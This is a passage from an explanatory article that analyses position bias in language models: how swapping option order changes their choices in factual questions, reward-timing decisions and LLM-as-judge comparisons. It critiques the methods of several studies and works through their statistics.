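| Medium: no passage | 66.2 / 28.8 | 69.5 / 66.2 | 76.5 / 61.2 | 69.3 / 76.2 | 63.7 / 76.1 |
| High: irrelevant answers | 64.8 / 10.8 | 41.1 / 59.0 | 61.6 / 26.2 | 25.6 / 52.2 | 70.5 / 28.8 |
| WebGPT answers | 83.7 / 37.2 | 73.6 / 56.3 | 79.1 / 49.0 | 64.9 / 69.6 | 78.8 / 50.5 |
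| Reddit arguments | 41.1 / 75.8 | 30.2 / 82.3 | 32.1 / 80.8 | 47.0 / 76.6 | 17.8 / 82.0 |

On the Italian questions, the difference between the two orders grew for all five models when the passage was removed, and grew again when the answers were irrelevant. It averaged about 3 points with the passage, 15 without it and 35 with irrelevant answers. This is good evidence that order matters more when the content gives a model less basis for choosing.

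At the high level, both answers are wrong, and Labruna and colleagues arbitrarily treated one as the better, so the "accuracy" there does not measure correctness. The figures still show an order effect, because the two numbers in a cell would be about equal if position made no difference.

Invalid replies complicate the comparison. The models were supposed to answer only A or B, but failed to in 0.2% of cases at the low level, 4% at the medium level and 14% at the high level. Llama gave no valid reply to about a quarter of the questions with irrelevant answers. It chose the first answer about 65% of the time and the second about 11%, in either order. These shares add up only if invalid replies count as wrong. At the medium level, Llama gave 507 invalid replies when the right answer came first and 2,026 when it came second. If those also count as wrong, part of the fall from 66.2% to 28.8%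 comes from failures to answer. Among valid replies alone, Llama chose the right answer about 71% of the time when it came first and 39% when it came second, which is still a large order effect.

An invalid reply may be reasonable when both answers are irrelevant. Labruna and colleagues suggest that future tests let models say that neither answer is valid.

A constant offset would also produce a growing difference like Llama's, as explained in the first section. Counting only valid replies, the method described there gives Llama an offset of about 0.5 with the passage, 0.7 without it and 1.8 with irrelevant answers. The first two estimates are probably too low, because averaging over questions of very different difficulty hides part of an offset. Llama's results therefore don't establish that its bias grew.

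But a constant offset can't explain a change of direction. Gemma 3 leaned slightly towards the first answer when there was no passage and towards the second when both answers were irrelevant. Microsoft's Phi-4 did the reverse, and more strongly. For these models, removing information must have changed the offset as well as the gap between the answers.

Llama, Gemini 1.5 and Phi-4 favoured the first of two irrelevant answers, whereas every model in Yin and colleagues' experiments favoured the second of two options in the lowest tier. Poor options therefore do not always lead a model to favour the second one, at least when the task is to answer a factual question.

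Labruna and colleagues claim that positional bias grows "exponentially" with uncertainty, which would mean that each equal increase in uncertainty multiplies the bias by the same factor. But they tested only three levels of uncertainty and had no measure of the distance between them, so removing the passage may have raised uncertainty far more or far less than replacing the answers did. If the two steps were equal, Llama's results would contradict the claim, because the difference between its results in the two orders quadrupled at the first step and grew by less than half at the second. Only Gemini 2's difference grew by a similar factor both times. The instructions also changed. The models had to choose the correct answer when they had the passage, and the answer they considered more correct or plausible when they didn't.

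### Answers and arguments judged by people

On WebGPT, four of the five models leaned towards the first answer, and Gemini 2 leaned slightly towards the second. Labruna and colleagues kept all 14,346 pairs in which the two human scores differed at all, so the set mixes near ties with clear wins. Sorting the pairs by the size of the score difference would have tested the near-tie account without changing the task.

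With the Reddit arguments, all five models favoured the second message, by 30 to 64 points, including the models that favoured the first of two irrelevant answers. Each of the 807 pairs combines a reply that changed someone's mind with the most similar unsuccessful reply from the same discussion. The models saw the two replies but not the original post.

Labruna and colleagues suggest that models have learned from online debates that a later message often rebuts or improves on an earlier one. That is plausible, but the Reddit prompt also differed in casting the model as a "Persuasion Detector" and labelling the texts Message 1 and Message 2 instead of A and B. Presenting the WebGPT answers in the same format would show how much of the reversal comes from the prompt.

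It is also unclear how close these choices were for the models. Averaged over the two orders, the models chose the successful argument between 50% and 62% of the time. A model could score 50% because it had no preference between the arguments, or because it had clear preferences that matched those of the Reddit users only half the time. The large order effect makes the first explanation more likely for many pairs, but using that effect to prove the choices were close would be circular.

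### Sooner and later rewards

A choice between sums of money allows finer control, because an experimenter can change the value of an option without rewriting it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. In nine conditions, the prompt also stated a time horizon, the date by which the outcome would count, ranging from one month to 50 years. A tenth condition had no horizon. The three later sums, eight framings of the scenario and two label styles gave 48 choices per condition, and each model faced every choice in both orders.

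The table covers four of the models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that chose the later reward, and the second is position consistency.

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42 / 29 | 34 / 31 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 3 months | 34 / 31 | 8 / 83 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 6 months | 14 / 73 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
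| 1 year | 55 / 23 | 47 / 6 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 2 years | 82 / 65 | 50 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 1 / 98 |
| 5 years | 92 / 83 | 53 / 6 | 0 / 100 | 3 / 94 |
| 10 years | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 20 years | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 95 / 90 |
| 50 years | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 | 82 / 73 |
| None | 99 / 98 | 96 / 92 | 94 / 92 | 88 / 92 |

If near ties expose order effects, position consistency should fall where a model switches from the sooner reward to the later one. At first sight, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, seems to fit this prediction. It always chose the sooner reward at six months and the later one at ten years. At the three horizons in between, it chose whichever reward was presented first in almost every pair.

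This match is partly arithmetic. A pair that flips adds one answer for each reward, so a model that flips on every pair will choose the later reward exactly 50% of the time, whatever caused the flips. A share near 50% is therefore not independent evidence that the choice was close.

The steady pairs, those that did not flip, provide a better check, and the two percentages in each cell show how many went each way. Qwen3-4B, a sibling of the Instruct model, chose the sooner reward in every steady pair at six months and the later reward in every steady pair at two years. At one year, it chose the later reward in 8 of the 11 steady pairs. Judged by the steady pairs alone, its preference therefore switched at about one year, where consistency was also lowest. The Instruct model chose the sooner reward in all three steady pairs at one year, had no steady pairs at two years, and chose the later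 reward in all three at five years. This agrees with the near-tie account, though three pairs are very few.

Qwen3-4B also flipped on about 70% of pairs at horizons of one and three months. Neither reward arrives by then, so these choices may instead be close because both options fail.

Claude Opus 4.7 switches to the later reward between the five-year and ten-year horizons, and the experiment tests no horizon in between. Its perfect consistency on both sides of that gap is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves at the switch. GPT-5.4 also moves almost entirely to the later reward within that gap.

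The amounts of money provide a better test for these two models. When the prompt stated no horizon, GPT-5.4 always chose the later reward if it was $300,000 or $500,000, but only 62.5% of the time if it was $100,000. All four of its flips must therefore have been among the 16 pairs with the smallest amount, and none among the other 32. Opus 4.7 also had four flips, and its figures show that they were all at $100,000 too. Because only the amount changed, this is the study's clearest support for the near-tie account, although it rests on eight flips. The Instruct model does not show the same pattern, since two of its four flips were at $100,000 and two at $500,000.

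Some of these choices should not have been close, because only the six-month reward arrives within horizons of one, two and five years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues count choosing the later reward as an error at these horizons, and describe the Instruct model as polarised by position instead of uncertain. That description is compatible with a weak preference between the rewards, which the model may have even when the right answer is obvious to a careful reader.

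### Do newer and larger models flip less?

Some evidence suggests that order effects are weaker in larger, more capable models. GPT-4 was less sensitive to order than InstructGPT on all five of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's question sets, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that order effects become rarer as models grow. In the money experiment, the models that reliably chose the six-month reward at horizons of one to five years were mostly large commercial ones.

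But a model can be steady because it has a small offset or because few of the choices are close for it. With no stated horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later reward 94% of the time when it came second and 17% when it came first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the figures were 100% and 23%. Opus 4.7, the largest of the three, barely moved, with 96% and 92%. Steadiness did not simply increase with size, though, since Qwen3-4B, which has only four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), moved even less, from 100% to 98%. Qwen3-4B prefers the later reward so strongly that it could have a sizeable offset that barely changes its choices. A fair comparison would measure the offset on pairs that each model rates as equal. Claude 4 Sonnet's colour choices came closer to such a test, and it leaned as heavily as the small models.

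The order of background information in a prompt can also affect a model's answer. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 304 questions about daily life, such as what people usually have for breakfast. Each question had four valid options drawn from different cultures. In one version, the prompt also listed a fact about each option, for example that eggs are a popular breakfast food in the US. Arora and colleagues rotated the facts separately from the options, so the first fact did not always belong to option A.

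If the order of the facts had no effect, a model would choose the option that goes with the first fact 25% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 27.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose it 42.2% of the time. Haiku chose the same culture's option under all four orders of the facts in 69% of cases, and GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 36%. Neither size nor age explains the ranking well. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen3 8B both chose the first fact's option about 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Nano, which did worst, is newer than Llama 3.3.

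The test shows that the order of supporting information can influence a choice even when researchers have balanced the order of the options. These rates do not measure a preference for the first option, since GPT-5.4 Nano chose option A 21.5% of the time when the prompt contained no facts, slightly less than chance. The choices were not generally near ties, because the models chose British and American options far more often than Ethiopian or Nigerian ones.

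Haiku's good result does not carry over to other tasks, so a ranking of models by steadiness on one task is a poor guide to their steadiness on another. Haiku strongly favoured the second reward in the money experiment and the first of two names in Blumer and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge*, order affected its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries, compared with 329 for the older GPT-4o-mini. Haiku chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one.

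There appear to be no published order-swap results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, the newest flagship models in autumn 2026. The closest evidence comes from slightly older or smaller models, and it is mixed. In Yazan's test, order barely affected the open model Gemma 4 31B, as with GPT-5.6-Terra. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model of similar size, changed the winner in nearly half of the decisive pairs, as did Claude Sonnet 5.

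A small average effect can hide a large one in a particular model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, found a primacy bias of only 2.1 points across models in a preliminary test. Few of those choices seem to have been close, since 83% of the combinations of model and question produced the same answer in all 33 attempts, including 12 with the order reversed. In later questions, GPT-5 Mini was the main exception. It favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely, but the last-listed option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points in a yes-or-no question.

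A highly accurate model can also have an order offset. In *SciTrue* (2026), Claude Opus, apparently version 4.8, had to choose which of two images supported a scientific claim. It was right about 97% of the time when the supporting image came first, as in the original order, and 82% when it came second. In log-odds, that is an offset of about 1, so the model would choose the first image in 73% of perfect ties.

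The effect also depends on the subject of the questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), two models labelled only as Claude and GPT answered policy questions with the options in random order. On two-option questions about arms control, GPT chose the second option 61.8% of the time and Claude 54.7%. On those about nuclear proliferation, both models chose each position almost exactly half the time.

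## Language models as judges of similar answers

In practice, many of the close choices that models make are between answers written by other models. Developers use LLM judges to compare answers because paying people to do it is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The prompt contains a user's question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge writes a short explanation, then names the better answer or declares a tie. The prompt also includes an instruction not to let the order of the answers influence the decision.

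That instruction often fails. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. GPT-4 called GPT-3.5's answer more detailed and organised when that answer came first. When Vicuna's came first, GPT-4 called Vicuna's more detailed and wrote that GPT-3.5's lacked some of its depth. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only one order.

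Ranking similar systems involves many close comparisons. Ten systems make 45 pairs, but the final order depends on the nine pairs of systems ranked next to each other, which tend to be close in quality. Comparing a new version of a model with the previous one is difficult for the same reason.

The difference in quality between two systems is only a rough guide to the difference between their answers to a given question. If two systems each solve half of a set of maths problems, but never the same ones, they tie overall, yet every pair of answers is easy to judge because exactly one is correct. A strong system and a weak one may also answer an easy question equally well.

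### The 2023 experiments

To create near ties, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the opening questions of MT-bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, twice each at a temperature of 0.7. They then gave both answers to a judge. Because the same model wrote both answers, neither had an advantage on average. They also tried renaming the assistants and adding three solved examples to the prompt. Each cell below shows the percentage of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, then the percentage in which the judge favoured the first answer, then the percentage in which it favoured the second.

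| Judge | Standard prompt | Assistants renamed | Three examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 24 / 75 / 0 | 56 / 11 / 29 | 64 / 21 / 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 / 50 / 1 | 51 / 39 / 6 | 55 / 16 / 29 |
| GPT-4 | 65 / 30 / 5 | 66 / 29 / 5 | 78 / 10 / 13 |

With the standard prompt, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all leaned towards the first answer. Renaming the assistants made Claude-v1 lean towards the second, so part of its apparent bias towards the first answer was a preference for the label "Assistant A". Adding three examples to the prompt reversed GPT-3.5's bias and nearly eliminated GPT-4's. The answers were the same throughout, so the direction of the order effect in these close choices depended on the prompt.

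In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the judge and changed the systems being compared. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of questions for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, 73.8% for GPT-3.5 against Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as a chat assistant. The last figure is clearly higher than the other two, which differ by only five questions out of 80, too few to rank them with confidence.

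Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a more dramatic demonstration in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. (This is not the Wang group that shuffled lists of labels.) Their judges scored each of two answers from 1 to 10, at temperature 0. The table shows how often Vicuna-13B won over 80 questions. A conflict is any change of outcome after the answers swap places, including a change from a win to a tie.

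| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Wins when first | Wins when second | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 93% | 93% | 5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 3% | 83% | 83% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 38% | 90% | 53% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 questions when Vicuna's answers came second, but on only two when they came first. An evaluator could therefore make Vicuna look better than ChatGPT, or much worse, by choosing the order of the answers. ChatGPT was judging its own answers against Vicuna's, but any preference it had for its own was much weaker than the order effect.

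ChatGPT favoured the second answer in Wang and colleagues' experiment, whereas the GPT-3.5 judge in Zheng and colleagues' test favoured the first. Both judges were versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. Wang and colleagues asked for the scores before the explanation, but that may not be why the results differed, because GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the first answer when Zheng and colleagues asked for scores. The two groups also compared different answers.

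Replacing ChatGPT with Alpaca, a weaker opponent for Vicuna, cut GPT-4's conflicts from 37 to 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bias was still there but too weak to overturn a clear difference in quality. The additive model explains the drop in the same way, since Vicuna's lead over Alpaca would usually be larger than the offset.

GPT-4's verdict often changed with the order of the answers when their scores were within one point of each other, and it was fairly stable when the scores were at least three points apart. But GPT-4 also assigned the scores. If being listed first adds one point, it can turn a 7–7 tie into a win but can't reverse a three-point lead. Order-dependent verdicts would then cluster at small score gaps even if the scores had little to do with the quality of the answers.

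### Fifteen judges on 22 tasks

The largest study of the question is *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It covers 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, about 40 answering models, and 22 tasks from two benchmarks. On MT-bench, the judges compared answers from each of 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software-design tasks, they compared the work of each of ten models with a human-written design. The judges saw every pair in both orders. The paper reports over 150,000 judgments. The 15 main judges made about 105,600 of these, and most of the rest probably came from seven additional open models in an appendix.

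Shi and colleagues use three measures:

- Repetition stability is the share of repeated trials that give the most common verdict, averaged over questions. They asked a sample of the questions three times each, at temperature 1, without changing the order.
- Position consistency has the same meaning as in the first section.
- Preference fairness measures the direction of the remaining verdicts. It runs from −1, if the judge always picks the first answer, to 1, if it always picks the second.

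The formula for preference fairness reduces to a subtraction. Suppose a judge favours whichever answer comes second in r of n pairs and whichever comes first in p. Shi and colleagues multiply each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs, which gives r²/(r + p) − p²/(r + p). This equals r − p, and rescaling divides it by n. A judge that favours each position equally often therefore scores 0, even if order changed many of its verdicts.

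Consistency and fairness together give the share of pairs in which a judge favoured each position. GPT-4o was inconsistent on 24% of MT-bench pairs and had a fairness score of −0.12, so it favoured whichever answer came first in about 18% of pairs and whichever came second in about 6%.

Most judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the order effect in capable judges is not random variation. This conclusion holds better for some judges than for others. With three trials and two possible verdicts, the chance that two repeats disagree is twice the difference between the judge's stability and 1. GPT-4's stability of 0.97 on MT-bench implies that about 6% of its verdicts would change on a repeat, compared with 18% when the answers are swapped. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures are about 22% and 43%, so chance could account for half of its inconsistency.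 GPT-4o's stability was 1.00, so chance explains almost none of its inconsistency. These are rough estimates, since only some of the questions were repeated.

GPT-4o's result also counts against a constant offset, because its flips went in both directions and chance can explain almost none of them.

### Direction by judge and task

The table gives position consistency and preference fairness for eight judges. The last two are from the appendix. A positive fairness score means the judge leaned towards the second answer.

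| Judge | MT-bench consistency | MT-bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57% | 0.30 | 66% | −0.05 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 0.05 | 12% | 0.88 |
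| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | −0.21 | 54% | −0.45 |

On MT-bench, 11 of the 15 main judges leaned towards the second answer, although three of them scored only 0.01 or 0.02. One judge failed to give usable answers on DevBench, and four of the other 14 leaned in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. All four Claude models leaned towards the second answer on both, unlike Claude-v1 in 2023. Llama 4 Scout was an ordinary judge of chat answers but favoured the second software design in about 88% of pairs.

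We can't tell how much of the change between benchmarks comes from the subject matter, because the prompts also differed. It's also unclear which judges could declare a tie. According to the main text, it was those on DevBench, but according to the appendix, it was those on MT-bench. The appendix is probably right, since Shi and colleagues kept the original prompts and the MT-bench prompt allows ties.

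### The link between gap and consistency

Shi and colleagues estimated the quality gap from how often each model beat its fixed opponent. A model gets a full win when the judge prefers its answer in both orders, and half a win when the verdict flips or is a tie both times. The gap is the distance between the resulting win rate and 0.5, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

Every judge's consistency forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against the win rate, lowest near 50% and highest where one side nearly always wins. Many individual points lie far from the curve. Shi and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts consistency and fairness from several factors. The table shows how much the squared error of the predictions grows when one factor is left out.

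| Factor left out | Consistency, MT-bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, MT-bench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | 25% | 24% | 1% | 3% |
| Judge | 25% | 153% | 46% | 135% |
| Task | 2% | not in the final model | 7% | 2% |

The quality gap between two answers helps predict whether a verdict flips when their order is swapped, but it is very little help in predicting whether the judge favors the first or the second answer. That depends mainly on which model is judging. The average length of the answers hardly matters for either prediction, though a large difference in length within a pair could still have an effect.

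### A gap built from the judge's own verdicts

The relation between gap and consistency is partly arithmetic. Let w be the share of questions on which the judge prefers the tested model in both orders, and l the share on which it prefers the opponent in both. All other questions count as half a win, so the win rate is w + (1 − w − l)/2, and the gap, its distance from 50%, is |w − l|/2. Consistency is at least w + l, which can't be smaller than |w − l|, so it is at least twice the gap. A gap of 0.4 guarantees at least 80% consistency, and a gap of 0.5 guarantees 100%, whatever causes the flips.

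If a judge always picks the second answer, its verdict flips whenever the two answers are swapped. Each flip counts as half a win for each model, so every model gets a win rate of 50%. The measured quality gap would be 0 even if one of the models wrote nonsense.

Less extreme judges have the same problem. Suppose one model's answers are better on 90% of questions, and two judges always pick the better answer except on some randomly chosen questions, where they choose based on the order of the answers.

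| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions decided by order | 10% | 60% |
| Position consistency | 90% | 40% |
| Consistent wins for the better model | 81% | 36% |
| Consistent losses | 9% | 4% |
| Measured quality gap | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The answers are the same in both columns, and their closeness does not affect which verdicts flip, but the measured gap is smaller for the less consistent judge. The order effects made the calls look close, so a plot of these results would wrongly suggest that close calls cause order effects.

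The regression accounts for average differences between judges, but the same thing can happen within one judge if order affects it more on some tasks or with some models. The limit also applies to fairness, because a large gap leaves few inconsistent pairs, so the fairness score has to be near 0.

Shi and colleagues considered a measure that avoids this problem, the win rate among consistent pairs only, which would be 90% for both judges in the example. They rejected it because it leaves out the inconsistent pairs, which are often the close ones. Their choice is reasonable for ranking models but poor for testing whether closeness causes flips.

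This shows that the U-shaped curve is weaker evidence for the near-tie account than it seems, but not that the account is wrong. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats the finding that position bias is strongest when the gap is small, without mentioning how the gap was measured.

### What else differs between close and easy pairs

Even if the quality gap between two answers could be measured perfectly, its correlation with consistency across pairs could have other explanations, such as the type of task. In Zheng and colleagues' results by category, verdicts were consistent on 86% of maths and coding pairs, but on 42% of writing pairs and 36% of humanities pairs. Maths answers may differ more in quality, because one is often right and the other wrong. Maths may also be easier to judge because there is a definite standard to apply, whereas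 a judge comparing essays may choose by order even when one is better.

In Shi and colleagues' regression, the task adds little to the prediction of consistency once the quality gap between the answers is included. This suggests that task type is not the main reason the gap correlates with consistency. But the measured gap already reflects how often the judge changes its verdict when the answers' order is swapped, so it may absorb some of the task's effect.

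The fixed opponents also limit which close pairs the study includes. On MT-bench, a small gap means that a model performed about as well as Vicuna-13B, a modest model from 2023, so the close pairs come from middling systems and none compare two excellent ones. Yin and colleagues found that the direction of the order effect changed with the quality of the options, even when the options were well matched. Shi and colleagues can't test this with their design, because quality changes along with the gap.

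Each data point in the regression is also an average for one combination of judge, model and task, which on MT-bench covers ten questions. A model that easily wins five questions and loses the other five just as easily has a gap of 0 but no close calls. Some of the points far from the curve may be cases like this.

Shi and colleagues also find hard pairs by counting how many judges depart from the most common verdict. No more than three of the 15 judges did so on more than half of the MT-bench comparisons, and at least eight did on fewer than 2%. These figures don't show that close calls are rare in general, because the 30 models being judged ranged from very weak ones to GPT-4 and all faced the same opponent. Comparisons between systems ranked next to each other on a leaderboard would probably produce more disagreement.

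### Estimating the gap without the swapped verdicts

Controlled changes in difficulty, such as removing the passage that contains the answer, avoid the circularity because the experimenter sets the difficulty. Zheng and colleagues' near ties also avoid it, because we know without a judge's verdict that two answers from the same model are equal in quality on average.

A judge can also score each answer alone, so that the answers have no order. When GPT-4 graded MT-bench answers this way, GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94 out of 10, a version of Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. Vicuna scored much closer to GPT-3.5 than LLaMA did, which fits GPT-4's lower consistency on the closer pair (73.8%, against 98.8% on the other). This is better evidence for the near-tie account than the U-shaped curve, although it rests on only two pairs of systems. The scores and verdicts both reflect the same judge's preferences,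 but the scores were not calculated from the flips.

Repeating a question without swapping the answers can also indicate how close a choice is. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, did this with six judges at a temperature of 0.7. On 500 pairs of factual answers, each with one deliberately weaker answer, the judges repeated their verdict 97% to 99.9% of the time. On 439 pairs from datasets of human preferences, they did so 86% to 93% of the time, which suggests that these pairs were closer calls. Repetition is an imperfect measure because a judge with a strong order effect will also repeat its verdicts reliably.

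Repeating a comparison without swapping the answers shows how often a judge changes its verdict by chance. GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict on 81.8% of the preference pairs after a swap and on 85.6% after a repeat, so most of its apparent inconsistency was due to chance. For ChatGPT, the figures were 56.6% and 90.6%, a gap that indicates a large order effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that judges were more biased on preference pairs because the answers were closer in quality. But they tested order only on those pairs, so their data can't show that order mattered less on the factual pairs.

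Human ratings would be the most independent measure of how close two answers are, but people find close pairs hard too. In Wang and colleagues' study, three authors judged the 80 contests between ChatGPT and Vicuna. On average, each agreed with the majority verdict only 72% of the time, even though their own vote counted towards it. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the systems were evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were very unequal. A study that sorted pairs by human ratings would therefore need several raters per pair, or many of the pairs labelled close would be misclassified.

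### Fifty repeats of 29 questions

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and scored each answer separately another 50 times. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so they were close by the judges' own scores.

On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. But GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions and departed from its usual verdict more than 20% of the time on eight others. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, so a single flip may be due to chance even at temperature 0.

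Yagubyan calculates that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 such stray verdicts, enough to reverse a close ranking. A reversal is possible but not especially likely, because random errors partly cancel. If each error were equally likely to favor either system, a system that led by 55 wins to 45 would fall behind in roughly one rerun in ten. An order effect does not cancel this way if the same system is always shown first.

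GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's did so on 17. Yagubyan reports the first result as a significant primacy bias (p = 0.024) and the second as not significant (p = 0.458). With only 29 questions, the 95% confidence intervals for these shares are wide, about 54% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini and 41% to 74% for GPT-4.1-mini, so the two judges may not differ at all. If one of GPT-4o-mini's 21 questions had gone the other way, its p-value would have been 0.06. Repeating each question 50 times makes the verdict on that question more certain but leaves the sample at 29 questions.

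A more basic problem with the design is that answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini. The paper describes A as the answer presented first, but also describes the order as randomised between trials. If the order was random, a majority for A reflects a preference for GPT-4o-mini's answers, not for the answer shown first. If A always came first, the two preferences can't be separated. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own answers.

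The same uncertainty affects the questions on which a judge never changed its verdict. A judge that always picked the first answer would look perfectly reliable if the order were fixed, but would split its verdicts about evenly between the two answers if the order were random. Swapping the answers' positions and counting the verdicts separately for each order would show whether the judge was choosing by position.

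In *BayesJudge*, order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 pairs of summaries. It favoured the second summary in 273 of these pairs and the first in 27, so it does not favour the first answer in general.

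## Indifference or a distorted preference

When a model's choice changes with the order of the options, it may have no preference between them and so choose on some other basis. Or it may have a slight preference that the order overrides. Researchers have argued for both explanations. If the model has no preference, choosing the first option is no worse by its own standards, though it may be unfair to an applicant who is always listed second. If the order overrides a preference, the model chooses an option it would otherwise have rejected.

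### "Always pick A" as a way to express indifference

*Utility Engineering* argues that order effects in close choices reflect indifference. The study tests whether a model's choices fit a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the model prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked models which of two they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times at temperature 1, in both orders, and pooled the answers. Their utility model has no term for order. It gives each outcome an average utility and a spread, and uses these to predict how often a language model picks one outcome over another.

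For some pairs, the models didn't reliably choose the same outcome in both orders. In a sample of these low-confidence pairs, GPT-4o often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". An appendix argues that models express indifference this way when a question doesn't let them state it. In its main example, a choice between money and a car, GPT-4o took the money in both orders when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. Its choices responded sensibly to the amount, and they changed with the order when the two options were close in value.

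The researchers also tested how well the fitted utilities predicted choices that had not been used in the fitting. Across many language models, the predictions were much better when the researchers averaged the answers over both orders. Averaging turns "A both times" into a 50–50 split, so they took the improvement as strong evidence that these flips represent indifference.

However, any additive offset would produce the same improvement. Without averaging over the two orders, a utility model with no order term treats the offset as part of the outcomes' value. Averaging removes most of this error whether d is zero or just small. Suppose b is 2. If d is zero, the language model picks an option 88% of the time when it is first and 12% when it is second, an average of 50%. If d is 0.4, the figures are 92% and 17%, an average of 54%. A utility model could fit either set of averages well.

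The held-out test is therefore good evidence that a model with order effects can still have meaningful preferences. It does not show that "always pick A" expresses indifference, or that it is a learned strategy, as the appendix's title claims. The consistent lean towards one letter doesn't establish either claim, because a constant offset would also cause it.

Strict indifference doesn't explain the car example well. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,500. It could be indifferent between the car and each of the two sums only if it didn't care about the extra $500. An offset would explain such a range, because the model's choice changes with the order at every amount for which |d| is smaller than |b|. The paper reports results for only three amounts, so the width of the range is unknown, but it would be a coincidence if the one exact point of indifference were a round $3,000.

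A range can also come from "preferential gaps", which *Utility Engineering* mentions. These are pairs of outcomes that an agent does not rank at all, and a small improvement to one of them need not create a preference. To distinguish a gap from an offset, an experimenter could raise the sum in small steps and record the probability of choosing the money in each order. The probability should rise steadily with the sum if there is an offset, but stay flat and then jump if there is a gap.

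In Yin and colleagues' lower quality tiers, the order effect shifts from first place to second. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models use a single position as a placeholder for "no preference", since it is unclear why that position should depend on how good the options are.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Yin and colleagues argue that order often overrides real preferences. They show a model both orders equally often, compare its choices at temperatures 0 and 1, and use the results to define three classes. The last column of the table restates their definitions in terms of the additive model.

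| Class | Share for option A at temperature 0 | Share for A at temperature 1 | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for A | about 100% | above 50% | d is larger than \|b\| |
| Fragile preference for A | about 50% | above 50% | d is between 0 and \|b\| |
| Indifferent | about 50% | 50% | d is 0 |

At temperature 0, a fragile preference and indifference look the same, because the model picks by position in both cases. At temperature 1, they can be told apart, because A's average probability across the two orders is above 50% whenever d is above zero, however large the offset.

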